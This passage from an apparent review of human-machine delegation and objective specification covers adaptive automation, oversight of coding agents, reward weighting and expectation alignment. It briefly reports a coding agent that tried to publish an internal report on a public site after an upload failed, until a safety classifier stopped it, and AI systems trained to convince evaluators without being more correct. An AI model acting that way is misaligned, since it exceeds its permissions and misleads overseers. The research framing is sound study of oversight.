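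That last result matters for using delegation to let one person run a large fleet, because choosing how much detail to give takes effort, and a person with eight robots may have no attention left for it. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) call the evidence for delegation preliminary and leave open whether the benefits survive high workload and stress.

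In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) proposes that the order given to a system should also determine what it reports back. Like Israelsen and Ahmed, he doesn't expect the system to explain everything it does. A dispatcher who only called "Deliver" would then expect to hear about a threat to the delivery, but not about each turn. One who specified the river road would also expect to hear if the truck left it.

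### Designing for interdependence

Delegation works best when the subordinate can do the job alone once it has its orders. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from the cases where it can't, or where it could but would do better with help. They call the dependence required in the former case and opportunistic in the latter, and they ask designers to support both. Three properties make this possible:

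- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions. The truck also needs to be able to predict the dispatcher, at least well enough to estimate how long an answer will take.

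Johnson and colleagues use an interdependence table to find out where a design needs these properties. The designer breaks a subtask into the abilities it requires and rates each party twice, once as the performer and once as the helper. A performer can do all the work, can do it all but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it. A helper can make the work more efficient, can make it more reliable, is indispensable, or can't help. The table below does this for one subtask of the delivery, passing a junction near the gang's last known position. It assumes the company has fitted a radio link to its trucks.

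| Ability needed | Truck performs | Dispatcher helps | Dispatcher performs | Truck helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the gang | Can, not reliably | More reliable, with street cameras | Needs help | Indispensable: sensor readings |
| Find out why a sensor is silent | Needs help | Indispensable: can phone the repair crew | Can, not reliably | More reliable, with times of last readings |
| Choose to go on, wait or turn back | Can, not reliably | More reliable | Can, not reliably | More reliable, with a forecast for each choice |
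| Drive | Can | Can't help | Can't | Can't help |

The silent sensor is the weak point because a truck handling the junction alone cannot determine whether the sensor has broken or the gang has smashed it. The designer can derive three requirements from that row. The truck must show the dispatcher which sensor is silent and since when, report how long it has before reaching the junction, and wait when ordered to. Locating the gang requires less, because a camera sighting would be useful but the truck can continue without one. Driving adds no requirements, so the company does not need a remote steering system.

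The method is laborious, however. A delivery with 30 subtasks, each requiring four abilities, needs 480 ratings like these, all based on the designer's judgement. The main evidence for the method is that Johnson's team used it to design the controls for a simulated humanoid robot and came first in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. This result is hard to interpret because competing teams differ in many ways besides their design method.

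Coactive design and Miller's view of transparency are fairly compatible in practice, although coactive design requires more observability and Miller warns against too much. The interdependence table identifies when the dispatcher can contribute, and the truck can limit its reports to those times.

### Who may change the division

No division of work suits every moment of a run. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo distinguish adaptable automation, in which the user decides when the machine takes over or gives back a function, from adaptive automation, in which the system decides. They see a trade-off between the two, which they credit to Miller and Parasuraman. Letting the user decide adds to the user's workload, while letting the system decide makes the system less predictable.

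The extra workload tends to come at a bad time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of a pilot who has to reprogram the flight management system in the last minutes of descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. Taking control back can also be slow, even when the system prompts the person to do it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulated car at 70 miles an hour and asked them to resume control from the automation without time pressure, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car travels about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. A dispatcher who has to put down the telephone, find the right truck on a map and understand its situation would probably need longer.

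A system that switches control automatically needs a trigger, which can be an event, a drop in the user's measured performance, physiological signs of strain, a model's prediction that the user will be overloaded, or a combination of these. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 1997 study in which Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a tool that worked out descent paths. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated less strain when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

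Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also report an experiment with a performance trigger. Participants supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for icons that changed. One condition had no automated help. In another, software began identifying the aircraft's targets at a fixed point in the mission. In the third, which used the performance trigger, it did so only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes. The three conditions did not differ before the help began. Afterwards, participants in both automated conditions noticed more changes than those working manually and reported a lower workload, and those with the performance trigger noticed the most. Answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. Help seems to work better when it goes to people who need it. However, measuring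 performance takes tens of seconds to many minutes, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo doubt that such a trigger would be quick enough in a real mission.

The other drawback is unwanted switching. If the dispatch software takes over launch decisions whenever more than five trucks are on the road, and the number goes 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 over ten minutes, control changes hands four times. The dispatcher may then approve a launch that the software has already made. A rule that hands control to the software at seven trucks and returns it at four would cause no switches in the same ten minutes, but it would leave the dispatcher without help at six. Tomašev and colleagues foresee a similar problem when software agents keep reassigning a task to one another, and suggest cooling-off periods.

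*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust held up better when events or the person's state triggered the change in automation, and when people could see the change and quickly reverse it. Performance-based switches could erode trust when they were opaque or badly timed. This finding qualifies the icon experiment, in which the performance trigger did well on situation awareness, because a mechanism can help people in the short run and still discourage them from using it.

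Some systems compromise between user and system control. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that, at least initially, an adaptive system should either ask permission to take over or announce that it will do so unless the user objects. They would let it act without permission only for specific tactical or safety responses. In a mixed-initiative system, either party can start the change. Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, tried this with a robot that searched indoor spaces. In one of their three experiments, teams did better when the robot drove and the person assisted than when the roles were reversed. Mixed initiative requires a rule for conflicts. If the truck decides to turn back just as the dispatcher orders it onward, one of them must have final authority, and both must know which.

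### Delegation to AI agents

Software agents can pass tasks on to other agents, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for the result. Suppose the dispatcher's software hires another company's truck for the last stretch, and that truck loses the doughnuts. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, responsibility follows the chain of contracts, so the dispatching agent answers to the dispatcher for the whole delivery, including the part it delegated, and seeks compensation from the hired truck's operator. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human to renew its authority. An agent has no money of its own, so some company or person would have to cover any liability it accepts.

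They want authority to be narrower than it often is now. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent can have standing permissions. For high-stakes tasks, it should get access only when needed and only until the task ends, if necessary after a person approves. When an agent passes on part of a task, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. The hired truck would receive one address and a gate code that expires in an hour, but not the customer list. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should withdraw its permissions along the whole chain.

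Clear roles also protect the people in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which a person who has no real control is placed in a process mainly to take the blame. They also worry that human and artificial subordinates carry out a certain range of instructions without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain does this, a small misunderstanding at the top can spread far down the chain. They propose that agents question ambiguous requests, but not so often that the person starts approving everything. All of this is a proposal, and they report no experiment that tests it.

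Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, divide authority differently, between command and control. Command means setting a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and control means carrying it out. They criticise "meaningful human control", an influential standard in debates on autonomous weapons, which they interpret as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They argue that it requires a communication link that an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed for which armies want autonomy. Their alternative borrows from mission command, a military tradition with Prussian roots, in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The human commander remains responsible throughout.

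They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A commander has to send an unconscious soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and asks for a notification and a recommendation if any deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle slows down on a dusty track, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and only reports this. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the notification finally arrives.

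Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative one would want from a human subordinate, but it can also be read as exposing a gap in the order. The commander asked for a notification but did not specify whether the vehicle should wait for a reply, or what it should do without a link. The detour took 2 minutes 48 seconds against a limit of 2 minutes, a small difference on a 40-minute journey, but a vehicle that stopped at the tree to wait would arguably have been following the same order. A dispatcher who delegates in this way should therefore state what the vehicle is to do when nobody answers. Because the story is invented, it can illustrate good delegation but cannot show whether a real vehicle would interpret its orders so sensibly.

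### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents now provide data on how people delegate in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, which at that time asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and its stopping.)

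Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the rise may follow from the setting itself, because users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up earlier. Among interruptions with an identifiable reason, the most common reason (32 per cent) was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

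Claude Code also handed control back to users. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This is mixed initiative in everyday use, though the figures don't measure whether the agent asked at the right moments.

Later data cast doubt on step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per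 cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the classifier. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point in return for all the effort of approving commands. This comparison calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people use it with fewer interruptions. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so they may well have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if approval becomes a habit. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default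 for most individual and team subscribers. It returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When Claude Code presents a plan, by contrast, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may reject a plan only because their taste differs, so the rate doesn't measure vigilance. But it suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of individual steps, which supports Playbook's idea of putting the user's effort into giving the order. Approving a plan can't replace checks on the steps, however. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. A user who had read and approved the original plan would have had no reason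 to expect that step.

### Teammate or tool

An agent that asks questions, proposes plans and takes over work looks more like a colleague than earlier automation did. Lyons and colleagues think the comparison is useful because designers can learn what to build from research on human teams. They argue that the social elements of teamwork, such as communicating intent and sharing an understanding of the task, are central to teams that include machines. The National Academies committee defines a teammate by its function and likewise uses the term to draw attention to coordination and interdependence. Every row of the interdependence table raises the question of what the truck needs to know about the dispatcher, which someone who thinks of the truck as a tool might never ask.

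Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor because designers who imitate human teammates may neglect what machines do differently from people, and may obscure the fact that people remain responsible. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that designers can combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it. This works well without anyone regarding the camera as a partner.

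Hepworth and colleagues do speak of machine teammates, but one of their examples supports him. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant. The soldiers might conclude that it has grown attached to the sergeant and treat it like the platoon's dog, when a quirk in its reward function actually makes it favour familiar signals. Soldiers who believed in the attachment would predict the vehicle's behaviour wrongly once the signals changed. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that trust between commander and machine is one-way.

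In *Can Computers Be Teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 people work on a task with a computer. Some were told that they and the computer depended on each other, and others were only given a shared team identity. The shared identity had no detectable effect. Participants who believed in the interdependence felt part of a team, rated the computer's information more highly and went along with it more. If this holds for current systems, calling the truck a tool in the manual would do little to keep the dispatcher sceptical, because the effect comes from interdependence. Designers who build in more of it, whatever they call the truck, should expect the dispatcher to become easier to persuade, including when the truck is wrong.

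## Stating the objective and the lowest acceptable result

Dividing the work determines who approves the launch and who picks the turns, but the truck's software also needs a definition of a good run. The dispatcher can supply part of that definition, and a designer has usually supplied the rest in advance, often as numbers the dispatcher never sees.

### What the user has to decide

A full objective for the delivery run has six parts.

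| Part | How the user can express it | On the delivery run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of the world to bring about | The customer has the doughnuts |
| Hard limits | Conditions that no advantage can outweigh | Never cross the bridge |
| Priorities | A rate of exchange between competing goals | One theft is as bad as a delay of 100 minutes |
| Tolerance for risk | A cap on the chance of a bad outcome | No route with more than a 5 per cent chance of capture |
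| Conditions for asking | Events after which the system must consult the user | Ask if a sensor on the route goes silent |
| Acceptance threshold, $z^*$ | The lowest result that counts as satisfactory | Arrival within 60 minutes |

Hard limits and priorities are easy to confuse because a reward function puts everything on one scale. The truck's software loses 100 points for each step on the road. If a step takes five minutes, a 300-point penalty for crossing the bridge is equivalent to a 15-minute delay, and the truck will cross whenever doing so saves more than 15 minutes. To make the bridge a real limit, the designer has to remove the crossing from the moves the software can choose. The software must then report failure if no other route exists.

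Tolerance for risk is separate from a priority, which is a measure of how bad a theft would be. It is a cap on how likely a theft may be, and the cap applies however much time the risky route saves.

In the problem Israelsen and colleagues describe, the designer has fixed nearly all of this. The dispatcher can send the truck or cancel, and can judge the forecast against a threshold. The priorities are set in the reward function. The designer chose a 2,000-point difference between arriving and being caught after the same number of steps, without consulting the dispatcher. That difference equals the penalty for 20 steps, so the software treats a theft as equivalent to 100 minutes on the road.

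Israelsen and colleagues also note that a truck that can deliver doughnuts could deliver medical supplies. The drive would be no harder, but a theft would matter far more. A dispatcher who cannot change the priorities must either send the medicine by a route chosen for doughnuts or cancel a run that might have been acceptable on a safer route. The dispatcher also cannot add a limit the designers never allowed for, such as saving fuel or avoiding potholes. Military practice leaves more of these choices to the person in charge. Hepworth and colleagues note that under mission command, the commander also sets the risk threshold.

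### Priorities: an example with two routes

Suppose the truck can take either of two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and carries a 10 per cent chance of capture. Route B takes 35 minutes and carries a 2 per cent chance. If a capture counts as $w$ minutes of delay, the average costs are

$$C_A = 20 + 0.10w, \qquad C_B = 35 + 0.02w$$

The two routes are equal when $0.08w = 15$, or $w = 187.5$. Route A is better below that value, and route B is better above it.

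| Cost of a capture, $w$ | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 30 | 37 | A |
| 300 minutes | 50 | 41 | B |

With the designer's figure of 100 minutes, the truck therefore takes route A. A dispatcher who had to choose $w$ without seeing any routes might well give a similar figure, by counting the price of a load of doughnuts but forgetting the repairs, the insurance claim and the customer's next order. The consequences are easier to judge over 100 runs, in which route A saves 25 hours of driving and leads to eight more thefts. Some dispatchers who said "100 minutes" would reject that trade-off.

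Priorities stated as percentages can also be ambiguous. Suppose the dispatcher says that safety should count for 70 per cent and speed for 30 per cent, and the software picks the route with the lower score. If it measures risk in percentage points, route A scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 and route B scores 11.9, so it picks B. If it measures risk as a probability between 0 and 1, A scores 6.07 and B scores 10.51, so it picks A, even though the dispatcher's instruction is the same. A statement that safety matters more than speed has no definite meaning until someone specifies the amounts of safety and speed being compared.

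A better question is when two concrete outcomes would be equally good. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) uses such questions to find the ratio between two weights. Here the software could ask how long route B would have to take before the dispatcher had no preference between the two routes. An answer of 28 minutes implies $w = 100$ and 44 minutes implies $w = 300$, so the dispatcher never has to name a value for $w$.

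Even that question assumes that the dispatcher has a preference to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often form preferences only once they learn what the options are. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and went through ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference or request examples or a technical explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75 per cent where they had asked for an explanation. The study didn't test whether they would have kept to these preferences in a real shop, and choosing a sweater is much simpler than judging a risk of theft. But it suggests that a dispatcher may be able to state a deadline at once, need to see a few routes before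 judging a risk, and need an explanation before having any view on how old a sensor reading may be.

### Why the acceptance threshold is separate from the reward

The reward function determines which route is chosen, and the acceptance threshold is used only to judge whether the result will be good enough. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons against using the reward function for both purposes.

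Reward totals mean little to a user. With the truck's values, a threshold of 0 points requires the truck to arrive within ten steps, or 50 minutes, without getting caught. To require arrival within 60 minutes, the dispatcher would have to set the threshold at 1,000 − 12 × 100 = −200 points.

The totals also depend on the scale of the rewards, which a designer can double without changing the truck's behaviour. An arrival then earns 2,000 points and each step subtracts 200, so a threshold of −200 allows only 11 steps. This unintentionally tightens the dispatcher's standard from 60 minutes to 55. A threshold in minutes avoids this problem.

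An average score can hide disastrous outcomes, whether they are rare or common. The two policies compared earlier both averaged 100 points, but the steady policy always arrived after nine steps, while the risky policy arrived after two steps in 65 per cent of runs and lost the cargo in the rest. The steady policy always meets a 60-minute limit but never a 30-minute one, and the risky policy meets either limit 65 per cent of the time. Which policy is better therefore depends on the standard, which the planner's average does not reflect.

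A user can therefore set $z^*$ in whatever terms matter, and can set more than one. Israelsen and colleagues mention the rate of successful deliveries, the share of doughnuts damaged on the way and the number of police tickets. The standard can also come from company policy or a professional body instead of the dispatcher. (A later section explains how the software turns the distance between its forecast and $z^*$ into a statement of confidence.)

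One drawback of keeping the two apart is that the software can choose a route that does worse by the user's standard. Suppose the travel times are certain and the dispatcher cares only about arrival within 60 minutes. Route A meets that standard 90 per cent of the time and route B 98 per cent. With $w$ at 100, the software picks route A and correctly forecasts 90 per cent. The dispatcher now knows how good route A is, but the truck still won't take route B. Israelsen and colleagues ask that the two measures agree, so that a policy with a higher value also does better against the user's standard. When they disagree, someone has to change the priorities, because a more accurate forecast does not help.

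### Four ways to express an objective

The parts of an objective can reach the software in different forms, and each form asks something different of the user.

| Form | What the user must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Give each goal a number | The answers depend on units, defaults and the wording of the question |
| Ranked outcomes | Choose between concrete runs | The number of comparisons grows with the number of goals |
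| Constraints | Give a cutoff for each quantity | A plan that narrowly misses one cutoff is out, however good it is otherwise |
| Natural language | Write a sentence or two | The software has to supply the missing numbers |

The weights people give depend on how a system asks for them. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017) reports an online experiment on public budgets in which participants rarely moved a weight below its default of 5 and instead raised the others, so their stated priorities looked more balanced than their other answers implied. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) asked 100 people about a robot that had to keep its route short, avoid risk and collect packages. Each person gave priorities in four ways: as percentages, on rating scales, by comparing the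 names of the goals and by comparing routes drawn on a map. Because different methods can give different weights, Chen and colleagues kept a range of weights for each goal. They then showed participants a route that fitted their range beside an arbitrary one that did not. Participants preferred the fitting route about 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance, which is a real but modest effect given how much effort went into the questions. A range is still useful because it shows when a person's answers don't determine which route is better. If a dispatcher's answers put $w$ anywhere between 100 and 300, either route could be right, and the software should show both.

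Even trained practitioners find it hard to express an objective as numerical weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning (training software by reward), all with advanced degrees, to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. They watched pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and tried to find weights that agreed with the expert's choices. After every change, five participants saw the total reward their weights gave each clip, so they could check each pair against the expert's choice. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final weights touched down on the target in 20 per cent of attempts. The other six saw the same totals and a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. They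 made about 44 adjustments, and their landers succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the groups were so small, but a dispatcher without this training is unlikely to do better by typing in eight numbers.

Ranking outcomes requires less of the user than setting numerical weights. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) first have the user list objectives and ask why each one matters. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimize passenger discomfort". The designer then finds something measurable for each, such as the trip time in seconds. Finally, the software works out the weights by asking "would you rather" questions about invented trips. The questions only need to settle the ratios between weights, because only those ratios affect a choice. With time and theft there is just one ratio,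 $w$. If it lies somewhere between 0 and 400 minutes, each well-chosen question can halve the range, so five answers can narrow it to a range 12.5 minutes wide. Shi and Knox present the theory but do not test it on people. Their method also assumes every answer is correct, so one careless answer could permanently rule out the user's true priorities.

People most naturally write requests as constraints, and they often include too many. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* that most cutoffs in a request are preferences the user would trade for something better, and only a few are deal-breakers. A dispatcher who asks for arrival within 30 minutes excludes route B, perhaps unintentionally. Asking for arrival "within 30 minutes, or within 40 if the chance of capture is below 3 per cent" would allow route B.

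Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such additions on 88 travel-planning tasks, using a simulated user with hidden preferences. A planner that followed the original cutoffs found a plan the user would accept in 12 per cent of tasks. Adding one correct trade-off raised this to 55 per cent. With the preferences dropped altogether, the figure was only 8 per cent, so the cutoffs were informative. On 87 shopping tasks, the same planner improved from 26 to 38 per cent with a trade-off added. These gains probably overstate what a trade-off would add to an ordinary request, because the study included only tasks in which a worthwhile trade-off existed. The researchers checked the simulated user against 20 people, whose individual choices agreed with it 76 per cent of the time.

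They also compared ways of discovering the trade-offs, using the same language model and the same limit on the user's effort. Asking questions about preferences led to an acceptable plan in 22 per cent of the travel tasks, while showing the user plans just outside the request did so in 35 per cent. This fits the sweater study, in which examples often helped people who couldn't answer a question directly. For the dispatch office, these results suggest showing route B even when it breaks the stated deadline, unless the dispatcher has marked the deadline as a hard limit.

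### Objectives in natural language

Users can state an objective most easily in a sentence, and language models can now turn that sentence into a reward function. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with doing this for long tasks. An ordinary reward function, $R(s, a)$, scores an action in the present state. Suppose a dispatcher with several deliveries says, "Finish all the bread orders before starting on the doughnuts, and keep away from the gang while carrying doughnuts." To score the first half, the software needs a record of which delivery it has just completed, which the present state may not include.

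Qian and colleagues' method uses two reward functions. The high-level one scores the choice of the next subtask, given the present state and the previous subtask, and the low-level one scores each action, given the current subtask. They prove that this pair can express instructions that a single "flat" reward over the same states and actions cannot. A designer could instead add the previous subtask to the state, but would have to foresee the need. A language model receives the instruction, a description of the task and parts of the simulator's code, and writes several candidate reward functions as programs. The system discards programs that don't run, trains an agent on each of the others and keeps the agents that still complete the task.

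They tested the method in three simulated settings. In a rescue scenario, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In a kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. In a household scene, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and stay away from a stool when handling an egg. Fifteen people then watched videos from the rescue scenario, and another fifteen watched videos from the kitchen. They rated how well the behaviour matched the written instruction, from 1 to 5.

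| What participants rated | Two-level reward | Flat reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: one type of supply at a time | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Rescue: overall match | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 4.47 | 1.70 |

Ratings for avoiding hazards were unsurprisingly similar under both methods, because the current state shows whether the agent is carrying something. The kitchen result is more surprising, because a flat reward could have expressed the chopping order, but the language model rarely wrote one that did. Letting it write in terms of subtasks made the programming easier.

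The two-level method had one advantage in the comparison, because its prompts split the instruction into a part about order and a part about execution, while the flat method received a single combined description. Some of the gain may come from that split, which a real user would have to make or leave to the software. Participants judged behaviour against instructions that the researchers had written, so the study shows that people recognized the behaviour a text described, but not that they could write a text describing what they wanted. Of the rescue agents that the two-level method produced, 54 per cent received a perfect score from every participant on both instructions, so a user who picked one at random would have had a fair chance of getting a flawed one.

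Language leaves the rates of exchange open too. "Keep away from the gang" doesn't settle how many minutes of detour are worth a given reduction in risk. Qian and colleagues told the language model the approximate size of the task's own reward, so that its additions would be neither negligible nor overwhelming. Within those bounds the model chose the numbers, and with them the priorities. A dispatcher who gives an order in words should still see a few routes that result from it. (The next section covers errors in a stated objective, and what a system can learn from the user's behaviour.)

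### Deciding in advance when the system must ask

No objective covers every case, so the user also has to decide when the system should stop and ask. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) includes this decision in a broader proposal for AI agents that take too many small actions for a person to review. The user writes down the terms of the work beforehand, lets the agent act within them, then inspects what it did and revises the terms. A full set of terms covers the purposes and their order of priority, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand control back.

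Baum and colleagues list four sorts of condition for handing back control. For a truck with a radio link they might be as follows:

- Uncertainty: the estimated chance of capture on the remaining route rises above 5 per cent.
- Novelty: the truck meets a road closure that is not on its map.
- Stakes: the cargo is medicine, and the planned route passes within two junctions of the gang.
- Drift: over the past month, one district has received most of the late deliveries.

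Drift is the hardest to notice because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sound reasons, such as a full calendar, but it mostly turns down students, who tend to write at short notice. The research leader would object to the pattern, though perhaps not to any single refusal, and a condition that checks each decision separately would never be triggered.

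Asking also takes time, and we can use the two routes to estimate how long a wait is worthwhile. Suppose the truck is at the fork and the software assigns equal probability to $w = 100$ and $w = 300$. If the truck takes route B without asking, it loses 7 minutes in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 3.5. Route A would lose 4.5 on average. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer takes less than 3.5 minutes to arrive. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a purely theoretical work, adds monitoring, deferring and deliberately doing nothing to the alternatives to acting. A truck that waited at the fork for the next sensor reading, for example, might not need the dispatcher.

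Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write complete terms on the first attempt. Much of the content, such as an employer's confidentiality rules, comes from the user's roles, and users may not realize they have adopted a default until they see the agent act on it. They suggest testing draft terms in simulated runs before the agent starts real work, as a dispatcher might replay last month's deliveries under a new limit. Their paper is philosophical and reports no trial of the idea. They also insist that written terms achieve nothing unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to them. If a dispatcher forbids streets near schools but the truck's map doesn't mark schools, the truck will keep using those streets.

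## Checking and correcting the system's understanding of the objective

A user can state an objective carefully and still get a result nobody wanted. The user may misjudge what the system can do, misjudge what it will do to maximize the stated reward, or leave out something that seemed too obvious to mention.

People who misjudge what a system can do often leave something out of the objective they give it. Suppose the dispatcher believes that trucks cannot enter the market square because the city closed it to traffic last year. The square has since reopened, and the truck's up-to-date map shows it as open. The dispatcher would not want a truck among the market stalls but never says so, thinking that no truck could get there.

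The effect of a reward is also easy to misjudge. A dispatcher who wants closer tracking might ask the designer to add 150 points for every position report. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, so it now gains 50 at each junction. If later rewards count in full, the truck scores more by circling a safe block before it delivers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for a stated goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a theoretical result that raising the score on one reward can lower the score on another in all but trivial cases, such as a reward that is the same whatever the system does. The result applies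 when the system may follow any policy, including ones that choose at random.

Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Restating the objective would not have helped, because the reward was already right. The truck's software plans directly for a stated reward, so misspecification is the more immediate concern.

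### Asking about unstated expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, judge whether an objective is wrong by comparing the system's behaviour with what the user expected. They write each expectation as a constraint on how often the system visits a set of states, given by a comparison sign and a number. "Stay out of the market square" means a frequency of exactly zero, and "reach the customer" means a frequency above zero. The user chooses a reward that, if their beliefs about the system were right, would lead only to behaviour that meets every expectation. The reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal in the system's actual model breaks an expectation.

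This definition does not mention a "true" reward function, and Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there may not be one. They imagine a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has confused the two, so no reward both looks right to the supervisor and makes the robot press the safe switch. The expectation that the robot will end up in the safe state is correct under either belief about the switches. But the example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for being in the safe state would work whichever switch led there, which is a good reason to specify outcomes instead of actions where possible.

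The algorithm tries to recover the user's expectations from the reward. It assumes that the software already has the user's model of the task, here the dispatcher's beliefs about the road map, and that each expectation is either "visit this state" or "never visit it".

1. On the user's map, find every state that no optimal route visits. Anything the user wants avoided must be among these, or the user would not have accepted the reward.
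2. Find every state that all optimal routes visit. Anything the user wants visited must be among these.
3. On the system's own map, look for a plan that avoids everything found in step 1 and visits everything found in step 2. If there is one, use it without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, find the plan that departs least from these requirements and ask about the states where it departs: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" Make each confirmed requirement binding, drop the others and search again.

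Suppose the best route on the dispatcher's map follows the river road, but the truck's map shows that the road is flooded and the only way round is through the market square. The software asks whether the truck must use the river road and whether it must avoid the square. It doesn't need to ask about junctions where its plan does what the dispatcher would expect. If the dispatcher says that the truck doesn't have to use the river road but must avoid the square, the software reports that it has no acceptable route.

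Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of simulated grid, such as mazes and rooms joined by doors, in four sizes with five random versions of each. The simulated user's map was always slightly wrong. The algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, with the most on a grid of 121 squares, and its average running times stayed below four minutes. A method that guessed the user's expectations without asking violated about 1 to 6 of them on average, and another method that asks questions solved no problem within 30 minutes.

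The question counts are the most informative result. The guessing method was a simplified version of inverse reward design that left out its main inference step, so its errors are weak evidence about how the full method performs. The new algorithm broke no expectations, but this follows from its assumptions. It had the user's exact map, and the answers to its questions came from the correct solution rather than from a real dispatcher, who might be careless by the twelfth question.

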